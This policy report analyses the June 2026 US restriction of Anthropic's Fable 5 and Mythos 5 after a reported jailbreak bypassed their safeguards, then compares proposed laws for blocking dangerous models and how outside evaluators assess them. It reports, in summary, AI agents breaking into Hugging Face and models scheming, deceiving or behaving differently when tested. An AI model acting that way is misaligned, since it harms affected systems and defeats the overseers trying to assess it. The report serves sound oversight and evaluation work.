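David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, made most of the administration's public case. He said on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past the barrier between Fable 5 and the hacking abilities of Mythos. In Sacks's account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

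Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. When it later tested this claim, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not easily get elsewhere.

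More than 100 security specialists made much the same argument in an open letter on 14 June. They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Alex Stamos, the organizer and a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 people had signed by 16 June.

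The signatories knew the field, but most were probably relying on other people's descriptions of Amazon's paper, which was not public (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*). Many also work in cyber defense and would have wanted the models back. Their letter is good evidence that the reported abilities were common, but weaker evidence about how far the bypass could go.

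What else the technique could unlock matters more than what the researchers obtained with it. Anthropic's tests on other models addressed what the researchers had obtained. The company separately maintained that the technique reached only the margin of harmless requests that its classifiers blocked as a precaution. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), officials still believed after talks at the Commerce Department on 15 June that users could disable some safeguards and effectively reach Mythos's more powerful abilities.

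Government researchers from CAISI took part in those talks and later tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement is probably Anthropic's best evidence, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. But the public has only Anthropic's paraphrase, without the test results.

There was also no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic pointed out that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over them would stop nearly all new releases. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's finding would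 score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, all of which have an interest in where governments set the threshold.

### Amazon as assessor

Amazon came closest to being the outside assessor in this case, although no law had given it that role and it was hardly disinterested. Rozenshtein notes that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's cloud business sells access to Anthropic's models, and Amazon is a partner in Project Glasswing. It also develops its own Nova models, which compete with Anthropic's.

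Amazon's interests conflicted. It stood to lose money as an investor and reseller if a popular model disappeared, which makes its warning more credible, but it might also have gained as a competitor. It also had to consider the safety of its cloud customers, who could be harmed if hackers gained a powerful new tool. These interests are a good reason for someone else to check its researchers' work, though they don't show that the researchers were wrong or acted in bad faith.

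It is unclear how thoroughly anyone checked Amazon's findings before the order. According to Digital Today, the administration had the National Security Agency review them and judged the evidence sufficient. However, neither side has described anyone repeating the test before 12 June. About a day passed between the first calls and Lutnick's letter, which would have allowed a quick attempt to reproduce the result but little work on its wider implications.

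Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that does assessments. He did not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss details.

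The four House members had asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of everyone who took part in them. They also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. These requests were sensible because Anthropic's complaint was partly about unequal treatment. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March.

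### How access came back

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to settle. Only weeks before, it had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials. Amodei stayed out of the negotiations, which helped reduce friction.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees to use it, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product will reach the wrong people, and found appropriate safeguards in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. The order of return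 makes some sense, since officials could vet a few dozen organizations much more easily than the general public.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests from ordinary users during routine programming.

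In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organizations. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving the government earlier access to models and safeguards, warning promptly about serious jailbreaks, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work toward a shared, voluntary industry standard.

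The two sides negotiated these terms in private, and the Atlantic Council objects that the settlement gives the next developer no clear guidance. Competitors can read what Anthropic promised, but they can't learn from it why Fable 5 was unacceptable in June or acceptable in July. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Yet four weeks earlier, Trump had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models in his executive order.

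Since the June 2026 episode, developers also have good reason to wonder what will happen if they refuse a government request to limit a release. Kessler said in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

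### The missing steps

The table compares Fable 5 with the imagined case of Lantern, which followed the FRONTIER Act's procedure and the correction stage that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

| Step | Lantern | Fable 5 | Missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for an assessor | A legal right to the records, staff and systems it needs | Testing by consent before release; Amazon's access not public | Partly |
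| An appointed assessor | A private body licensed by the Commerce Department | Amazon, which nobody had appointed | Yes |
| Correction of errors | The developer comments on a draft finding | Amodei argued his case by phone | Mostly |
| A finding with reasons | Written, and sent to the Secretary | No public finding; no reasons in the letter to Anthropic | Yes |
| Formal referral | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger | Phone calls from Amazon and other companies | Yes |
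| A decision by an official | The Secretary, who limits the order to outsiders | Lutnick, whose order included foreign staff | No |
| A hearing | On request, with a ruling within 30 days | Private negotiations | Yes |
| Court review | The developer may sue over a final order | A customer sued; the controls ended a week later | Partly |

The lack of a written finding probably did the most damage, because the other protections depend on having one. Anthropic could not correct errors in reasons it had not seen, and a judge would have had little to review. The Atlantic Council proposes that the bureau restrict a model only on a written finding from CAISI, and that emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence.

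Testing Amazon's examples on a few other models to correct the record might have taken only a weekend. If the administration was right about the danger, though, anyone in the world could have used Fable 5 for hacking during that weekend. An order limited to cybersecurity requests might have allowed time for the tests with less disruption. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the shutdown partly on the lack of such proportionate remedies.

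A formal procedure would not necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. Private bargaining ended the controls in 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have waited up to 30 days for a ruling after requesting a hearing, and it might have lost.

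## Who could order a block under the proposed US laws?

The leading House bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order a block on her own authority. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge for one. Another bill would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

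### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, has sponsors in both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried for months to get a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her. They released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which draws on that draft, as a stand-alone bill on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

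The Secretary could issue an order against any company that has trained a model above the bill's computing threshold. But only "very large" developers would have to hire an IVO, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A startup that built an equally dangerous model for less would have no IVO to report the danger. The Secretary would have to rely on the startup's own reports, tips from the public or her department's testers.

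### From referral to order

Northwick, the imagined developer of Lantern, is large enough to need an IVO. The IVO would monitor the company continuously and report to it and the Commerce Department at least every six months. If new information overturned an earlier favorable conclusion, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplemental report, including its view on whether the problem posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

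An IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of determining that it exists, not within 72 hours of the first alarming test result. An IVO could therefore spend weeks checking a result without breaking the rule. That would reduce false alarms, but Lantern would stay on sale in the meantime. An IVO that determined there was such a risk and didn't refer it could lose its license.

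Under the bill, the decision to order a block would belong to the Secretary alone, a member of the president's cabinet. She must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom she appoints, but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. She has no deadline for answering a referral and need not explain a refusal to act. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive referrals, but the bill gives them no power to issue an order.

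For a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that sets out the facts and her main reasons. If she has published methods for judging such risks, she must also apply them to the case in a technical assessment. But the bill's section on emergency orders doesn't require her to publish any methods, so she could avoid the technical assessment by not publishing any.

Every order must identify the model, describe the conduct that creates the danger, set a timetable for compliance and state what would end the restrictions. If Northwick could fix the danger, the order must also describe the fix, an explanation Anthropic did not get in June.

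### How long an order could last

A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgment. Before issuing one, the Secretary would normally have to warn Northwick and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. She could skip this step if the danger left no time for it, but she would have to explain why in writing and promptly offer Northwick a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lapses after 45 days at most. Suppose the Secretary serves one on Northwick on 1 March. If neither takes any further step, the order ends on 15 April. If Northwick asks for a hearing on 3 March, the Secretary must rule by 2 April, and the order lapses a week after the ruling. Northwick therefore has a reason to ask early, since doing so could end the order by 9 April.

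To keep Lantern off the market for longer, the Secretary would need a final order. She could issue one only while the provisional order was in force and only after ruling on any request for a hearing. If she ran out of time, the block would end, and she could not issue a second provisional order unless the facts were materially different. These rules would prevent her from using successive emergency orders to avoid making a full finding.

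A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so Lantern could stay off the market for years if the danger persisted and the Secretary justified each renewal.

### What an order could restrict

The Secretary could restrict Lantern without removing it altogether. Besides exempting some customers or requiring a safeguard, she could forbid certain uses, or close one channel, such as the API, and leave others open. Lantern's assessor was worried about attacks on water utilities, so the Secretary might let Northwick keep selling the model as long as it blocked requests involving industrial control systems.

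The bill doesn't expressly require her to choose the narrowest order that would work, but its rules on rescission encourage her to do so. She must lift any part of an order if lifting it would not create an imminent catastrophic risk. She must also lift restrictions once Northwick has met the conditions she set for ending them. Northwick could apply for either kind of relief, and she would have 14 days to answer in writing. She could summarily reject a second application that contained no substantially new facts.

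An order could suspend a model's development as well as block its deployment or internal use. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on Lantern's outputs. It would bind Northwick's affiliates and anyone who knew about the order and joined in the forbidden activity. A cloud company that knew of the order probably could not keep selling access to Lantern for Northwick.

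The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with sensitive details removed. The Secretary doesn't have to publish a provisional order, so the public might learn of a block only when customers noticed that the model was unavailable. Congress would know sooner, because the Secretary must send the responsible committees a copy of any order within three days.

A company that violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Ninety days of violations could cost $900 million. That would ruin a startup, but it would be less than 2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that brought in $50 billion a year. Executives at a large developer would probably worry more about the criminal penalties. Anyone who willfully violated an order, or directed someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison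 and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

### The cost to the states

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office has said the act would federalize frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States could still protect minors, apply their general laws to AI companies and regulate how businesses and individuals use AI.

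California and New York currently have no power to block AI models, and the bill would remove one way they could create it. It would expressly bar states from requiring developers to obtain certification or other approval related to catastrophic risk before release. That would rule out a state licensing system and probably much of the assessment scheme that two California lawmakers proposed in June.

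A simple ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, seems to fall outside the three areas because it would not require a developer to publish, report or submit to an audit. Developers would dispute this reading, and the bill doesn't settle the question.

California's and New York's disclosure rules could stop applying well before the federal ones began. The bill sets no later start date for overriding state rules, so the override would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the first IVO assessments would probably come after that.

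The June discussion draft would have overridden state laws on AI development generally, but only for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer subjects and has no expiry date. Several civil society groups and unions criticized the June draft. Ted Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

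### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 left lawmakers to choose between an agency that could block models itself and one that had to sue. A ban on further releases would last until the developer corrected its violations, and the agency could also seek fines for releasing a model with poorly controlled risks. Another option would require the agency to hold all equally capable models to the same standard. That rule would have supported Anthropic's complaint of unequal treatment over Fable 5.

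By October Anthropic had chosen the option of making the government go to court to block a model. Its representatives were privately promoting a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, to members of Congress, and Politico published the text on 16 October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department could not suspend a model itself, even after determining that the risk was imminent, and would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C. to do so. As reported, the draft left out the framework's option of letting an agency act first against imminent dangers.

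The judge could suspend a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which carries a Reuters account of Politico's report, adds that evaluators would have to notify Commerce of an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours run from when the assessor determines that the danger exists. An evaluator who discovered the danger in the first week of a two-month review could therefore have to report it weeks earlier under the FRONTIER Act.

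Under the AEGIS draft, no other federal agency or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, but it applies only when the government acts because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Reports on the AEGIS draft don't mention such a limit. Either clause would make it hard for the government to repeat what it did to Fable 5 under export controls.

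### The argument over the AEGIS draft

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that critics thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim, writing for the publication Transformer, called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it made blocking much harder and let evaluators certify themselves instead of requiring a license.

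Charlie Bullock of LawAI had a more mixed view. According to CNA, he called the draft "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act on X, but also "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done". His main worry was that without licenses, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This matters for blocking because an evaluator chosen for its leniency is unlikely to report an imminent catastrophe to Commerce.

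The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds as the draft, 50 people and $1 billion, so the thresholds don't explain why critics prefer it. Stanciuc notes that the draft's thresholds mirror California's laws. This consistency helps developers, who already assess their models against similar definitions, and a high threshold keeps officials from withdrawing a popular model over an ordinary defect. But neither bill would allow a block over a serious but smaller harm, such as if Lantern were about to help someone poison 40 people.

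The permitted causes differ. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits on its own. Under the AEGIS draft, as Politico described it, a judge could not suspend a model for giving people unique help with a nerve agent. That omission seems hard to justify.

Anthropic defended the draft in general terms, saying it carried out the company's June framework. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". That is true, because a judge could block a deployment by court order and enforce the order. But the framework offered several ways to do this, and Anthropic chose one of those that restrict the government most.

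There are good reasons to involve a judge. In the Fable 5 case, a court would have asked the government for evidence and heard Anthropic's answer. Going to court doesn't always cause a long delay, because American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours if a case is urgent enough.

Even so, the department would first have to turn a technical assessment into a legal case, and then a judge with no training in the subject would have to understand it. If Lantern's assessor was right about water utilities, the public would bear the risk during this process. The FRONTIER Act handles this better in an emergency, because the Secretary can stop the model first and justify the decision afterwards. But a careless or vindictive Secretary could also stop a safe model. Anthropic has an interest here, both as a developer the law would cover and as the only company whose models had already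 been restricted in this way.

The AEGIS draft would override state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act. In its June framework, Anthropic had argued that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". The draft would probably not meet that standard, because the framework's stronger options included an agency that could block models itself. By 20 October, Anthropic had told lawmakers that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The reported promise did not cover the court requirement or the licensing of evaluators.

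### Other federal proposals

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent the autumn negotiating their own bill. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The senators had published no text by mid-September.

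The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, which suggests a narrower bill than the House's. Like the House bill, the draft would override state AI laws.

Cruz blocked a separate Senate bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before their release. Such a board would have time to find problems while the developer could still fix them cheaply, but it would delay every covered model, including harmless ones.

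The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would go further towards requiring approval in advance. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they complied with the program. A developer that deployed one without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department, which has long experience of nuclear weapons, would be the assessor, so the bill would rely much less on private evaluators than the FRONTIER Act would.

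Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an AI system caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary would not need to predict a disaster from test results, which avoids much of the dispute about evidence, but the order would come too late for the first victims. The bill would also require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. This requirement would be a sensible addition to any of these proposals, since an order to stop a model is useless if the developer can't carry it out.

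In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public. The FRONTIER Act requires an official to make a finding about a particular model, but the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would apply to a whole class of work without such a finding.

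The table compares the main proposals. "Not reported" means that published accounts of the proposal do not mention the point.

| Proposal | Trigger | Assessor | Who decides | Maximum length | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed IVO for the largest developers; no referral needed | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable without limit | Overrides new duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
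| Anthropic's framework | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Independent evaluator | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | For a ban on further releases, until the developer corrects the violation | Overrides only what an equally strong federal law replaces |
| AEGIS draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk from one of three causes | Evaluator registered with Commerce | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Not reported | Overrides the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act; Anthropic is rewriting the clause |
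| Senate duty-of-care draft | Model judged unsafe | In dispute | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not reported | Overrides state AI laws |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Failure to comply with federal testing | Energy Department | The ban applies without a separate order | Until the developer complies | None stated |
| Lieu's shutdown bill | Certain catastrophic incidents | Not reported | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not reported | Not reported |

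### After the midterm elections

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had gained 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November, and said Congress could combine his AI bills into one package in time for a vote in December. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought Congress might use its last weeks to restrict exports of AI chips, and expected the main debate over frontier models to come in the new year.

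The November elections changed who will lead that debate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so Obernolte and Cruz will be in the minority. In September, sources described the Senate negotiators' draft as the only bill with a chance before 2027, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), but those negotiators will also have to start again on different terms.

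Trahan has already begun to use the change. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote that she was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted her revisions. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so California or New York could impose stricter rules on developers. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. The reported changes would not affect the Secretary's power to block a model.

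A bill written to satisfy Democrats would still need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto it. Overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans, even if every Democrat voted in favor. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as coming from "negative forces", CNA reported. But his administration restricted Fable 5, so it doesn't object to every block. It may object more to the FRONTIER Act's clause making the new procedure the only one available for imminent catastrophic risks. That clause names the president, so by signing the act Trump would give up the freedom to choose other legal tools, like those his officials chose in June.

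## Who performs the assessments, and what can they see?

Officials deciding whether to block a model will rarely have tested it themselves. They depend on a small group of government institutes, nonprofits and companies. In 2026, nearly all of these assessors needed the developer's permission to begin. The developer also set most of the limits on what they could see, which limited the conclusions they could support. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI expanded access by letting some evaluators work inside the companies.

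### The assessors

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. Both test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and UK AISI also studies whether models could escape human control. Both rely on developers to invite them, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access but has only about 40 safety staff.

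The best-known private assessors are small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of groups, mostly nonprofits, that were relatively unknown until the autumn. METR, in Berkeley, California, measures how much work models can do on their own and whether they might evade their developer's control. Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer does not share. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo's July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also covered strategic deception and sabotage. SecureBio specializes in biological risks.

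Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a commercial security company that tests whether models can hack. It raised $80 million in 2025. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026. The company Goodfire analyzes what happens inside a model as it works.

Developers often invite several of these groups to examine the same model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers. It had given assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of hacking, deception, long independent tasks and the planning of laboratory experiments. This variety is useful, but OpenAI chose the subjects and the testers. If no developer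 asks for a test of attacks on water utilities, officials may have no findings about such attacks to act on.

### What each level of access can prove

The lowest level of access is the one every customer has. Lantern's assessor sends it requests, with Northwick's filters running, and reads the answers. A successful attack under these conditions is strong evidence for a block, because any customer could repeat it. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence and can't show that Lantern is safe. If Lantern succeeds once in every ten attempts on average, an assessor who tries five times has a 59 percent chance of seeing no success.

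At the next level, Northwick turns the filters off. The assessor can now support a claim about what Lantern can do, and the gap between nine successes without filters and three with them indicates how much the filters help. Lantern's abilities without filters matter if someone might steal the model or find a jailbreak, and also for internal use, since a company's own engineers may work without the filters that customers get. But the assessor still can't tell whether Lantern failed the other 11 times because it couldn't finish the attack or because it recognized the exercise and held back. Earlier research by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

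Reading the model's reasoning helps with that problem, because many models write out their working before they answer, and an assessor may find a remark such as "this looks like a test" in the raw text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and this raw reasoning for the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

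An assessor with the model's weights can learn still more, by retraining a copy of Lantern to stop it refusing requests or by measuring the activity in its internal layers while it answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send queries failed. An assessor with such access can make a much stronger, though still not certain, case that nothing is hidden in a model.

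An assessor needs company records and interviews to learn whether Northwick's staff read the alerts from their monitoring system, because examining the model can't reveal this, however closely it is done. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Such evidence can support claims that the company follows its safety plan or would notice an attack in time. Those claims are essential to a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

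Assessors also depend most on the company's honesty for these claims, because the company usually picks the documents and knows which ones it left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns an Anthropic report that relied heavily on unpublished material, including an internal survey of how staff used models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

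Time also limits what assessors can see. Goyal and colleagues note that Charnock and colleagues include the length of an evaluation in their classification of access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved. They were originally going to spend two days there, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. Under the original schedule, they would have drawn their conclusions from less complete records.

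### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. An auditor at AAL-1 relies heavily on the company's statements and can mainly vouch for a particular system. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

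In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the best that existing assessments had achieved, and AAL-2 a near-term goal for the leading developers. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Assessors therefore cannot promise an official that a determined company hasn't deceived them. Their assessments are still worth considering, but a law that required such a promise before release would keep every frontier model off the market.

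The levels would be useful in the written reasons for a block. An AAL-1 audit could justify a block if it found a working attack, but an audit at that level that found nothing would be a weak reason to lift one, particularly in a dispute about the company's own conduct.

### Can more testing make up for less access?

Developers resist giving access because outsiders could learn their trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues examined whether auditors could compensate for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They used small neural networks, called probes, as simulated auditors, and varied each probe's depth of access to a model, number of queries and size. They worked out which combinations gave equally accurate audits. For example, if 100 queries with shallow access were as good as 50 with deeper access, an auditor could accept shallower access in exchange for more queries.

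The importance of access depended on the task. Queries and computing power mattered more than access when measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. The researchers tested this on 1,650 small models they had trained, giving the probes 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Access was decisive for catching a developer who substituted a false response for the model's real one, in an experiment that used 1,500 small models and up to 1,400 queries per model.

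The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Seeing a single hidden layer provided most of the benefit of access, while more queries and larger probes helped modestly. Larger probes still helped with kinds of lies that were not in their training data, but deeper access did not always help.

The results suggest that an assessor negotiating with a developer may be able to accept more limited access in exchange for more attempts if it mainly wants to know how often an attack works. If it suspects that the company is manipulating the evidence, it should insist on deeper access. These conclusions are tentative because none of the three tasks tested a dangerous ability and most of the models were tiny. The probes also show only the minimum an auditor could achieve, since a better method might get more from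 the same resources.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the arrangement with Faculty and acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

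The two companies have since made different arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that the team's six members had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its team's access as "scoped", meaning limited to agreed subjects.

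The table compares these two arrangements with an earlier pilot that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, ran at OpenAI. Details of the pilot come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Announced 15 October 2026 | Announced 16 November 2026; four months |
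| Team | Two people | Six people | Six people |
| What they can see | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessors do | Code, data, training results and unfinished models, for agreed claims and periods |
| Main limits | Company escort on site; devices could not leave the premises | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and selects the staff whom Apollo may interview |
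| Publication | A broad summary; the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions | No company veto over findings; METR may publicly dispute redactions | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

METR's access at Anthropic is probably close to what Brundage and colleagues call AAL-2. Employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on related risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A team that can follow up on casual remarks is more likely to find problems that nobody thought to put in the contract.

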